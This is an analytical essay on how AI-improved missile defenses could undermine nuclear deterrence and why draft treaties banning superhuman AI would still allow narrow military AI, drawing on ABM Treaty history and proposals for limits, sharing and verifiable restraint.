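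The ratio depends on who is attacking and what they want. A small country might easily keep an invader from taking half its territory but lack the troops to defend all of it. A critic of defensive acceleration uses three imaginary countries to show how much this matters.

One country lies on open plains and its neighbor in the mountains. If the plains country attacks, it must spend three times as much as the mountain country spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. If the mountain country attacks, it needs only one-sixth of what the plains country spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives a "compound" balance:

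3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 favors attack, even though the mountains are easy to defend.

Multiplication is only one way to combine the ratios. The product equals what the plains country would pay to attack divided by what it would pay to defend itself, multiplied by the same fraction for the mountain country. If the product is below 1, attacking must be cheaper than defending for at least one of them. The critic concludes that both would prefer to attack, but that doesn't follow from costs alone. Suppose the mountain country would pay $10 billion either to attack or to defend. The plains country would then pay $30 billion to attack and $60 billion to defend. The plains country would save money by attacking, but the mountain country would not.

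Now the plains country builds a wall along its borders. The mountain country must spend as much on an attack as the plains country spends on defense, so that ratio rises from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, which favors defense. In the dollar example, the plains country can defend itself for $10 billion, not counting the cost of the wall, and no longer has a reason to prefer attack.

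But a third country, on the coast, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people, whom it cannot afford to protect. The wall keeps infected people from leaving the plains country, which makes attacking it much less risky for the coastal country. The critic supposes that the compound balance between these two countries is now 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, which suggests that the whole system now favors attack.

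That last step depends heavily on how one averages. An ordinary average of 3 and 1/50 is about 1.5, which would favor defense. Neither average includes relations between the mountain and coastal countries. The 1:50 figure is also invented. The critic accepts that how to combine the balances is an open question, and suggests giving more weight to conflicts that would do more harm.

But the danger from the coastal country doesn't depend on the arithmetic, because the wall removes that country's reason for restraint, just as a missile shield would remove one of its owner's reasons for restraint. The plains country might still be right to build the wall if it could also form an alliance with the coastal country or protect its own people against disease. Calling the wall "defensive" would not help it decide, though, and it would have to consider every neighbor's situation first.

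### Interceptors that hit satellites and sensors that find targets

Some defensive technologies can also be used directly in an attack. In February 2008 an American warship destroyed a failing American spy satellite with a modified SM-3 missile defense interceptor. A satellite is in some ways an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable orbit and doesn't normally release decoys. A defense system that would fail against decoy balloons might therefore still destroy the satellites a rival uses to detect missile launches. An attacker could use it to blind the rival just before a first strike.

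Other countries would find it especially hard to judge the purpose of interceptors in orbit. Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan that came out of SDI, would have given each interceptor its own sensors so that it did not need separate satellites to detect launches and guide it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). A rival that saw thousands of these interceptors overhead could not be sure whether they were meant to destroy its missiles or its satellites.

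Sensors raise a similar problem. A radar that follows an incoming missile can help people take shelter, but it can also locate the launcher. Satellites that watch mobile missiles to warn of an attack could also supply the missiles' coordinates for a first strike. Rough or delayed information may be enough for a warning, but an attacker needs precise locations that are only minutes old. As AI makes sensors faster and more accurate, a system built for warning therefore becomes more useful for attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that the same is true of AI that searches software for flaws.

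Even a device that can't hurt anyone may support an attack. Egypt's air defense missiles could only hit Israeli aircraft that came within range, but in 1973 they protected the Egyptian troops who attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal. Fixed fortifications can also help an attacker, though they are even harder to use offensively. In 1936, by Winston Churchill's account, Germany's foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies, because France could no longer invade Germany to help them. Germany annexed Austria two years later.

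Stephen Biddle, an expert on military strategy, argued in a 2022 article for Good Authority that skill, determination and tactics matter more than the mix of weapons. His argument is convincing for armies, which can use a tank to invade or to stop an invasion. It applies less well to nuclear weapons, because good tactics can't make up for losing the ability to retaliate.

The label "defensive" can still be useful. Jervis thought that some equipment, such as forts and warning systems, was mostly defensive, even if an aggressor might want it too. But governments can learn more from what a device could do, where it is and what other forces its owner has than from what the owner calls it.

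### Attack before the defense is ready

A defense can also increase the risk of war before it is finished. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They warn that if a leading military power expected its rivals to develop effective missile defense, it might feel pressure to attack before losing its advantage.

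A weaker state might attack before its rival finished a shield because it expected to be at the rival's mercy afterward. But a nuclear attack on a rival with a secure second strike would be suicidal, so a leader would probably try almost anything else first. Destroying a few orbiting interceptors before the shield was finished would be more tempting, since it would kill nobody directly, but it could still start a war if the rival mistook it for the start of a nuclear attack.

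The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The Soviet Union answered SDI with research and diplomacy, and no state seems to have gone to war to stop a rival's missile defense. But SDI was never close to working, so the Soviet Union never had to decide whether to act before the United States had an effective defense.

The American analysts Kent and DeValk studied this transition in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986). They concluded that the United States could move to strong missile defenses without passing through a period in which either superpower had a great incentive to strike first. They thought a stable transition would be less likely if the defenses were easy to attack, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy hardened targets without making their own forces harder to destroy.

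In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that a defense could stop accidental launches, unauthorized attacks and missiles from other countries without undermining first-strike stability between the superpowers. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level of defense. Kent and Thaler also considered effective bombers on both sides critical to any shift toward defense. Missile interceptors are not designed to stop bombers, so each side would keep another way to retaliate as missile defenses grew.

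Supporters of strategic defense expected the transition to be gradual. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* predicted that it would happen in stages over several decades and favored defending missiles early.

AI could make the transition much faster. Suppose a rival expects 100 of its warheads to survive a first strike, and each year the shield can stop 25 more warheads. The rival can keep up by adding 25 survivable warheads a year. If AI lets the shield's owner expand it to stop 100 more warheads in a single year, the rival may lose its ability to retaliate before it can finish one new submarine. A fast buildup gives rivals less time to plan an attack, but also less time to find a peaceful way to protect themselves.

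### When protection helps everyone

Protective technology is most likely to make everyone safer if it meets these conditions:

1. It guards against dangers that no state relies on for deterrence, such as disease, accidents and crime.
2. Other countries can get it too, at a price they can afford.
3. It adds little to its owner's ability to attack, and outsiders can check this.
4. It is safe to build in stages, so that a half-finished version doesn't give anyone a reason to strike.
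5. People actually install it and keep it working.

A national missile shield clearly fails the first condition, because nuclear states rely on being able to retaliate. If it uses orbiting interceptors, it probably fails the next three as well. Indoor air filters can meet all five. So can some of the measures MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend against biological weapons, such as stocks of protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs.

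Even these measures could alarm other countries if only one country had them, as a secret vaccination program could. If its neighbors had the same protection, a biological weapon would be much less useful against them, and fewer natural outbreaks would spread across borders.

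## Could a treaty that allows only narrow AI let one state dominate through defense?

A national missile shield fails most of the conditions a defensive technology must meet to make everyone safer. Yet three of the most detailed proposals for banning superhuman AI would let a government use narrow AI to build such a shield.

### What the proposals would ban and allow

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from AI that combines intelligence, autonomy and generality. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Below those caps, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties a system had. Under the tiers in the essay's *Appendixes*, a system strong in only one property would face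 no requirements during training. Developers of "narrow" systems, which have "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks," could also avoid the strictest legal liability.

A program that told warheads from decoys would be strong only in intelligence, where Aguirre defines "strong" as matching human experts. A program that also fired interceptors without waiting for a person would be strong in autonomy too. Its developer would have to register it, put it through independent audits and show that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. The national authorities in each place the program could operate would judge this. For a missile shield, that would usually mean the government that owned it.

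The appendixes contain no clause on military systems. In another chapter of Keep the Future Human, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that any AI in weapons and command systems must be "trustworthy and secure." This would make a shield less likely to malfunction, but a rival has more to fear from a reliable shield.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, would set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a full treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs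 would need no approval. A cluster of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, and the version of the paper in conference proceedings that July keep the same limits.

Under Article VIII of the draft, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities." The article's examples include drug discovery, materials science and robotics for specific tasks. Article IV lets the treaty's technical body approve larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, but the United States or China could veto any such exemption.

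No article of the treaty limits narrow military AI or missile defense. Military data centers would still face checks for banned training, but Article VII allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive sites. An appendix on how countries might work up to the treaty comes closest to a military limit. It suggests a pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure.

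An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same thresholds and no clause on military systems. It also lacks the sentence encouraging narrow research, so narrow tools would be allowed only if they stayed below the thresholds or won an exemption. An exemption would need two-thirds of a 15-member council, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The treaty's agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless they broke the rules. A rival might therefore never learn of a lawful training run for missile defense, whereas under MIRI's later draft the agency would tell both Washington and Beijing.

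### What the limits measure

The ABM Treaty restricted the number, type and location of interceptors and radars because they could weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. The AI drafts also set numerical limits, but use them to estimate how close a system might be to general superhuman ability. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they limit the number of operations used in training because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. As a result, a small program that let a shield stop a rival's entire retaliation could fall far below the limit, even though a chatbot that couldn't answer questions about radar could exceed it.

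Scher and colleagues borrowed the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other means of verification. They describe its limits on missile defense sites in a footnote but did not add similar limits of their own. They acknowledge that most large-scale dangers from AI come from increasingly capable tools, and that tools which undermine deterrence could start wars. However, they think humanity would probably survive these dangers but might not survive an AI able to take control for itself.

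This is a reasonable order of priorities, and one treaty does not have to solve every problem. The book's draft comes with a note that separate treaties would probably cover different parts of it. Governments also discuss military AI in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a series of summits on responsible military AI, according to SIPRI. These discussions have historically concentrated on autonomous weapons, so they too have dealt mostly with how a system works and less with how it affects the balance between states.

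Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory come closer to the ABM Treaty's approach. Their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), defines military AI arms control as limits on uses that seriously endanger public safety, "strategic deterrence, and global power balance." A missile shield could fall under those limits no matter how narrow its software was.

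### From a permitted tool to a shield

Suppose the United States and China adopt MIRI's draft treaty, and one of them decides to build a national missile shield. Its engineers would start by training separate tools to design engines, find lighter materials and interpret sensor data. They would not have to report any training run that stayed below 10²² operations. The other country would not see the tools, though it might notice a growing budget or a burst of hiring.

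A larger run would be harder to hide. The developer would have to report all of its training code and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to all of its data. The data for a program that recognizes decoys would show which ones the shield could detect, so the military would have a strong reason to keep its runs small. A foreign inspector could also refuse approval, and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusing. This veto is a real safeguard, but a country that used it against missile defense could expect the other country to block its medical and scientific runs in return.

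Rivals could see deployment more easily than any other step. They could photograph the silos and radars, count the rocket launches and track the satellites. The government deploying the shield would probably describe it as protection against accidents and small attackers, perhaps sincerely.

The treaty would give an alarmed rival little help. Article XII allows military action as a last resort, but only to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence. An amendment limiting missile defenses would need the consent of the country building them. The rival could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to send its large clusters of AI chips abroad or permanently disable them. It could not lawfully train a more powerful AI to catch up. It would have to respond with more warheads, submarines and decoys, and with its own narrow AI tools.

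Once the shield was in place, its owner could improve it by upgrading its software, without building anything. Aguirre prefers to control AI through hardware because software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and "can be instantly modified." The same properties make such upgrades hard to limit.

The table shows a hypothetical shield with 400 interceptors facing 100 warheads that have survived a first strike. Each warhead travels with four convincing decoys.

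| Software | How the shield uses its interceptors | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | Fires four at every object, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting | 81 |
| After an update that recognizes every decoy | Fires four at every warhead, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting | 4 |
| After a further update that improves guidance | Fires four at every warhead, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting | 0.2 |

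With the original software, the shield runs out of interceptors after engaging 20 warheads. After both updates, it has an 85 percent chance of stopping all 100. A rival's satellites would show 400 interceptors throughout.

The example assumes, in the software's favor, that each interception succeeds or fails independently and that the sensors can detect some difference between a warhead and a decoy. If they can't, no software update will help. Raising the hit rate to 80 percent might require new thrusters as well as new software. But a rival would not know which of these obstacles its opponent had overcome, so a cautious one might plan for the case in the last row of the table.

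Inspectors have solved similar problems with hardware. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish them. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers can examine parts of a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even if the methods improved, the owner of a shield could install different software after the inspectors left.

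The final step is coercion, which secrecy would make harder. A rival will not make concessions if it believes the owner's defenses have serious gaps, so the owner would have to show that its upgrades worked. A convincing demonstration would need realistic decoys, and the rival would learn from it which decoys to replace. The owner could bluff instead, but the rival might refuse to give in. Fear of a hidden upgrade could therefore lead rivals to build more weapons well before the upgrade gave its owner any power over them.

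### Would a shield be enough to dominate?

The best-known statement of this danger is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper lists "superweapons" that advanced AI might make possible, including a "defensive superweapon," an anti-missile system that would eliminate an opponent's ability to strike back.

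They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents in most contests while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure might provide it. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. Their examples include sensors that reveal every submarine or mobile launcher. A shield that stopped all retaliation would also create a strategic monopoly, because its owner could still threaten others with nuclear weapons.

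Hendrycks and colleagues mention the anti-missile system in only one sentence and do not explain how anyone would build it. They expect the greatest danger to come from a state with sole control of superintelligence, which could speed up all military innovation at once. A treaty that allowed only narrow AI would rule out superintelligence. Their claim therefore shows what a perfect shield would mean, but not that a state could get one using only narrow AI.

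There are several reasons to doubt that a shield would lead to dominance. One is that ballistic missiles are only one way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Suppose the shield stops 99 percent of 100 missile warheads, so one gets through on average. If the rival also fires ten nuclear cruise missiles from submarines, and air defenses stop half of them, five more weapons arrive. The rival could also send bombers or nuclear torpedoes, or smuggle a bomb into a port. To be safe, the shield's owner would have to block all of these routes at about the same time.

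Building the shield would also take years, even for a country with a large lead in AI, and the treaty might make such a lead harder to keep. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." Both countries would face the same limits on training, and both could use narrow AI to improve their decoys and missiles. In this respect, dominance through defense looks less likely under MIRI's treaty than in an unrestricted race. But one country could keep a lead in a narrow field, especially if the lead came from secret sensor data that no rival could collect.

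A state that wanted to dominate everyone would also face more than one arsenal. A shield with a 61 percent chance of stopping all 50 warheads left in one rival country would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping all 100 if two such rivals fired together. China might not risk its own cities to avenge Russia, but if Chinese leaders thought they would be next, they could share warning data and decoy designs with Russia long before a war. The United States has an advantage here because two of the other nuclear powers, Britain and France, are its allies.

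Being safe from retaliation also does not necessarily enable a state to rule other countries. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had no means of destroying American cities, yet it tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. This is an imperfect test because the American arsenal was small. North Vietnam could not attack the American homeland either, but it outlasted the United States in a long war. Nuclear threats are a poor way to govern people, and occupying a large country takes soldiers or a great many machines.

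A shielded state would more plausibly use its advantage for limited aims. It might seize a disputed territory or force a small nuclear power to disarm, if fear of nuclear retaliation was all that had held it back. Several such successes could bring it close to dominance.

Rivals might also act before the shield was ready. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." This threat is credible against a huge, visible data center but would do little against a tool that engineers trained in a week on 16 chips. To stop the shield, a rival would have to attack interceptor factories, launch sites or satellites instead, which would look much more like starting a war.

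### Could narrow tools do the research?

Pimpale's very cheap interceptors depend on an AI with broad engineering ability, which these proposals are meant to restrict. A narrow tool can propose a better nozzle or a lighter alloy, but someone still has to make thousands of parts work together, find out why a test failed and keep a factory running. The repeated attempts to fix the American kill vehicle suggest that this work is much of the difficulty.

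Human engineers could develop a missile shield with the help of tools, only more slowly. Aguirre makes this argument about science in general. He writes that physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists with powerful tools can make the discoveries themselves, and he says the same of medicine. People who support a ban because tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI should expect tools to help with a missile shield too.

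The proposals also differ in how narrow their permitted tools would be. Aguirre would allow smart, general "oracles" that answer questions but take no action. He also favors combining several limited components into a system that is "both highly general and highly capable," provided that people keep strict control of it. A missile defense agency could easily accept that condition. With a training cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's, such a system might do much of the engineering for missile defense.

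New tools built under MIRI's limits would be much weaker, but the draft treaty would let people keep using general models that already existed. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they counted 50 to 100 models above their own training limit. They judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become much more capable since then, and missile engineers could keep using them under a treaty signed now unless governments also restricted their use. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive than limits on training, and that monitoring use may become harder as models improve. The longer governments wait to sign, the more capable the general models they could still use for engineering, even under a treaty meant to allow only narrow AI.

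## What could make strong defenses less threatening?

The draft treaties on superhuman AI would still let governments build national missile shields, so rivals would need another way to make those shields less threatening. They could limit their defenses, share them, or expand them only while cutting their offensive forces. A country with a large lead in AI could also try to prove that it would not use it to destroy others, or accept restrictions built into its AI chips. Limits on defenses are the only one of these measures that nuclear rivals have put into practice so far.

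### Limits that a rival can count

A limit on defenses reassures a rival by capping how many of its warheads they could stop. The ABM Treaty capped the number of interceptors, and the two governments added measurable limits on other equipment. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* limited most large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, to a "potential" of three million. A radar's potential was its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, so a radar with a 100-square-meter antenna could emit no more than 30,000 watts on average.

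*Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* describes agreements that the United States and Russia signed in 1997 to distinguish regional missile defenses from national ones by interceptor speed. Under the agreements, the ABM Treaty would not restrict slower interceptors as long as nobody tested them against targets that resembled long-range missiles. The agreements never took effect, but they show that a treaty can limit what engineers learn from tests as well as what they build.

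| Feature | Limit | What better software could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | 100 at each permitted site, each with one independently guided warhead | How many interceptors the defender needs for each enemy warhead |
| Radars | A potential of three million for most phased-array radars | How well the defender tells warheads from decoys |
| Interceptor speed | 3 kilometers per second for regional defenses that were automatically exempt | How accurately each interceptor steers |
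| Test targets for regional defenses | No targets faster than 5 kilometers per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometers | How much engineers can learn from simulations instead |

A new treaty could account for hidden improvements by assuming that the other side's software is perfect. A force of 100 interceptors with one warhead each can destroy at most 100 enemy warheads, however good its software. A country that expected 300 of its warheads to survive a first strike would know that at least 200 would get past the shield.

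The same limit would not reassure a country with fewer weapons. If a first strike left China with 62 warheads, today's 44 American interceptors could engage only 11. With perfect software, they could stop 44, and the other 18 would get through. A limit of 100 interceptors might leave China unable to retaliate.

Limits on testing would also help, because few leaders would risk their country on software that nobody had tested against realistic targets. Baklitskiy and colleagues propose that the United States and Russia watch each other's interceptor tests and ban interceptors in space. Observers could measure a target's speed and see whether it released decoys. They would learn less if AI made simulations so good that engineers hardly needed flight tests.

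### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows how a rule about visible features can work even if nobody can inspect the software. The radar was in a 30-story building more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported that with fast computers it might direct interceptors defending missile fields. American satellites could not see what the computers did, but the ABM Treaty banned the radar's location and direction regardless of its software.

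Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But Vitalii Kataev, the adviser whose papers also record the Soviet response to SDI, wrote in a private note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. George Washington University has published the note.

The Soviet government spent years looking for a way to keep the radar or get something in return for it. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested that international staff could run it. According to the Office of the Historian, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to turn it into an international space research center, or to dismantle it if both countries agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for a set period. Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, and workers began taking the radar down the next spring, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar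 Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported. The dismantling began almost seven years after the United States announced that it had discovered the radar.

The Americans were right about the violation but probably wrong about the radar's purpose. Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk (2019)). The seven-year delay in settling the complaint did little harm because a nationwide defense would have needed many such radars, each of which took years to build. But a government could install new software across an existing shield in days, so the same process would be much too slow.

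### The dispute over new technologies

The treaty's negotiators knew that new inventions could make their limits obsolete. In 1971 Aleksandr Shchukin, by then a Soviet negotiator, asked why the treaty should ban technologies that would make the permitted defenses more efficient. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, replied that a limit of 100 interceptors might mean little if new technology made the defense far more capable.

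Their answer was Agreed Statement D, which covered future defenses "based on other physical principles," such as lasers, that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If either country created such a defense, the two would discuss specific limits on it, and neither could deploy it until they agreed.

In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test these technologies and restricted only their deployment. Until then, American officials had said that the treaty also banned developing and testing them in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. McFarlane's reading would have given SDI much more freedom. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) made a legal argument for his reading, which was that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's other articles already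 covered future technologies.

The day after the broadcast, Nitze sent McFarlane a secret memo, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. He called the legal question ambiguous but warned that the new reading could backfire. Another agreed statement, read on its own, permitted large radars for tracking objects in space. The United States could call the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a violation only by reading that statement in light of the whole treaty. If American lawyers took sentences out of context to help SDI, Soviet lawyers could do the same to defend the radar.

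After NATO allies protested, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the stricter reading for the time being, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. The argument returned at the Reykjavik summit a year later, when Reagan insisted on the freedom to test SDI and Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories. In April 1987 Gorbachev suggested that experts agree on a list of devices that neither country could put into space, but the Federation of American Scientists reported that a joint working group had made no progress.

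Agreed Statement D would not have restricted most of what AI could add to a missile defense. Better software improves a radar or an interceptor without replacing it, and the negotiators had decided to permit new technology that only assisted existing components. A new treaty could close this gap for interceptors by setting limits as if their software were perfect, because each interceptor can be used only once. That approach would not work for lasers, which can fire repeatedly, so the treaty would need to ban them or limit them separately.

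### Sharing a shield

Reagan hoped to make a missile shield less threatening by sharing it with the Soviet Union. Days after announcing SDI in March 1983, he told reporters that a future president could offer the Soviets the same defense. He made the offer to Gorbachev at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery.

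Even a sincere offer to share defenses might have made a crisis more dangerous. If each country had 1,000 warheads and a shield that could stop 100, a country that destroyed 90 percent of the other's force in a first strike could stop the remaining 100. Sharing would keep one country from dominating the other, but both would have a strong reason to fire first.

AI software would be much easier to share than interceptors, since copies cost almost nothing. But a rival with a copy could test decoy designs on it until the software classified some as warheads. The rival would then know how to get past the owner's shield. The owner might share an older version to protect itself, and the recipient could not be sure it had the best one.

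Special hardware might solve part of this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would let a foreign government use a model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The chips would hide how the software worked, but the foreign government could still test its decoys against it.

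Governments have come closer to sharing what their sensors detect. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026) describes several Russian offers. In 2007 Putin offered to share data on Iranian launches collected by radars at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and Armavir, in southern Russia. American officials considered the radars technically inadequate. According to Baklitskiy and colleagues, Washington hoped the radars would support the interceptors it planned to put in Poland, while Moscow wanted them to replace those interceptors.

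In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev proposed that Russia shoot down missiles crossing its territory toward Europe while NATO's defenses protected Russia. NATO rejected this as a threat to its members' obligation to defend one another. Two years later a group of former officials suggested a more cautious arrangement, in which each side would keep control of its own interceptors and filter its data before sharing it. In computer simulations by the American and Russian academies of sciences, pooling data doubled the efficiency of the defense. A rival would also learn less about a shield's weaknesses from filtered data than from a copy of the shield's software.

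### Defenses that grow as offensive forces shrink

Mutual Defense Emphasis, a strategy associated with the scholar David Goldfischer, would let countries expand their defenses only as they cut their offensive forces. The defenses would insure against cheating. If two countries agreed to keep 100 warheads each, either might worry that the other had hidden 20 more. A shield that could stop 20 warheads would make the hidden ones much less useful, while most of the permitted 100 could still get through.

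An article in Small Wars Journal applies this idea to the United States, Russia and China. China would pause its buildup while the other two cut their arsenals to roughly China's level. At first the three would defend only their retaliatory forces. They would then make further cuts together and begin defending their populations once their arsenals were very small.

The transition is dangerous because a shield that stops 100 warheads matters far more against 300 than against 3,000. The article proposes putting only one warhead on each missile. Suppose two countries have 300 warheads each and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker has only 100 silos to hit and can destroy them all with 200 warheads, leaving it with 100. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can use all 300 of its warheads and destroy only 150 silos.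 If the attacker's shield then stops 100 of the 150 surviving missiles, 50 will get through.

An attacker in a three-way rivalry would also have to keep some weapons in reserve, because the third country's forces would be untouched. But two countries acting together would have 600 warheads, enough to destroy all 300 of the third country's silos.

The three governments would check one another through joint data exchange centers, where their officers would share information about missile launches and interceptor tests. The centers could also help expose false alarms. The United States and Russia signed an agreement to set up such a center in June 2000, but it never opened, partly because the two countries could not settle legal and tax questions about the American staff.

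Launch data would show how many interceptors a country had tested and how fast they flew, but not how well they would perform with next year's software. The governments would again have to assume perfect software when they set the permitted number of interceptors.

The strategy also excludes interceptors in orbit, so the United States would have to change its Golden Dome plans considerably. And China has little trust in the openness the strategy requires. The article reports that Chinese officials see Western transparency proposals as attempts to probe China's capabilities and limit its rise.

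The article argues that as AI makes mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, countries will have more reason to rely on cooperative defenses. But a country that fears for its hidden missiles may instead want more of them, and so be less willing to make the cuts that are supposed to come first.

### Promises and locked weapons

A country far ahead in AI could try to convince its rivals that it would never use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this to prevent a war that a frightened rival might start while it still had a chance.

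Anyone can promise restraint, so a credible promise needs a penalty for breaking it. In the simplest model, an aggressive state that gains overwhelming power would get a benefit V from dominating its rival but suffer a penalty m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions doesn't work, because the money is gone whether or not the state keeps its promise, and an aggressive state would also be willing to spend it to avoid an early attack by its rival.

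The penalty must also remain large enough as circumstances change. A country that AI has made much richer and stronger may no longer care about lost trade or a bad reputation. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem." They also describe a "type shift problem," in which the country's intentions change because new leaders take office or the old ones find power tempting.

The closest thing to a trial of restraint in missile defense did not go well. In 2013 President Barack Obama canceled a planned interceptor for Europe that might have been able to hit long-range missiles. The cancellation was not part of any agreement, so Russia could not be sure it would last, and the SM-3 test in 2020 gave Russia more reason for doubt.

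Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make the penalty harder to escape by keeping many of its AI chips in another country. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Losing the chips would be a more concrete penalty than losing reputation. But a country with overwhelming military power might take its chips back by force, and it is hard to say how many would have to be kept abroad to deter it from breaking its promise.

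A more ambitious approach would make aggression physically difficult. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields," weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use in an attack. Patell and Guest set out three requirements for them:

1. Rivals must be able to confirm that the weapons have these constraints, and that the owner is not building others without them.
2. The constrained weapons must make up enough of the owner's arsenal that it could not simply attack with the rest.
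3. Neither side can fool the weapons about whether an attack has taken place.

A missile shield's interceptors already do nothing until missiles are on their way, but a rival fears that they will block its retaliation after their owner strikes first. A lock would therefore have to disable the interceptors if their owner had started the war but leave them working otherwise. A rival that could fool the lock could switch off the shield and then attack. A government seems unlikely to accept that risk, especially since the two sides might disagree about who started the war.

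Patell and Guest think simpler constraints would be more practical. For example, a missile could disable itself when it enters a certain country's airspace. A computer can determine the missile's location much more easily than it can determine who started a war. The United States already puts locks on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but these locks restrain individuals, not the government.

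Restraint looks more useful if rivals doubt that AI can give one country overwhelming power, or expect to catch up within a few years. A promise of restraint then only has to make waiting seem safer than attacking, and it doesn't have to last forever.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a tamper-resistant security processor to AI chips, a technology they call "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," or flexHEGs. The processor could prove to other countries what a chip had been doing, or stop it from running programs that broke agreed rules. A country could use flexHEGs to offer a "sovereignty guarantee," assuring others that its AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

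Rivals would first have to trust the chips. In one design, each device would contain two security processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 and a saboteur had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have about a 63 percent chance of examining at least one tampered device (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the saboteur had tampered with only ten, the chance would be about 1 percent.

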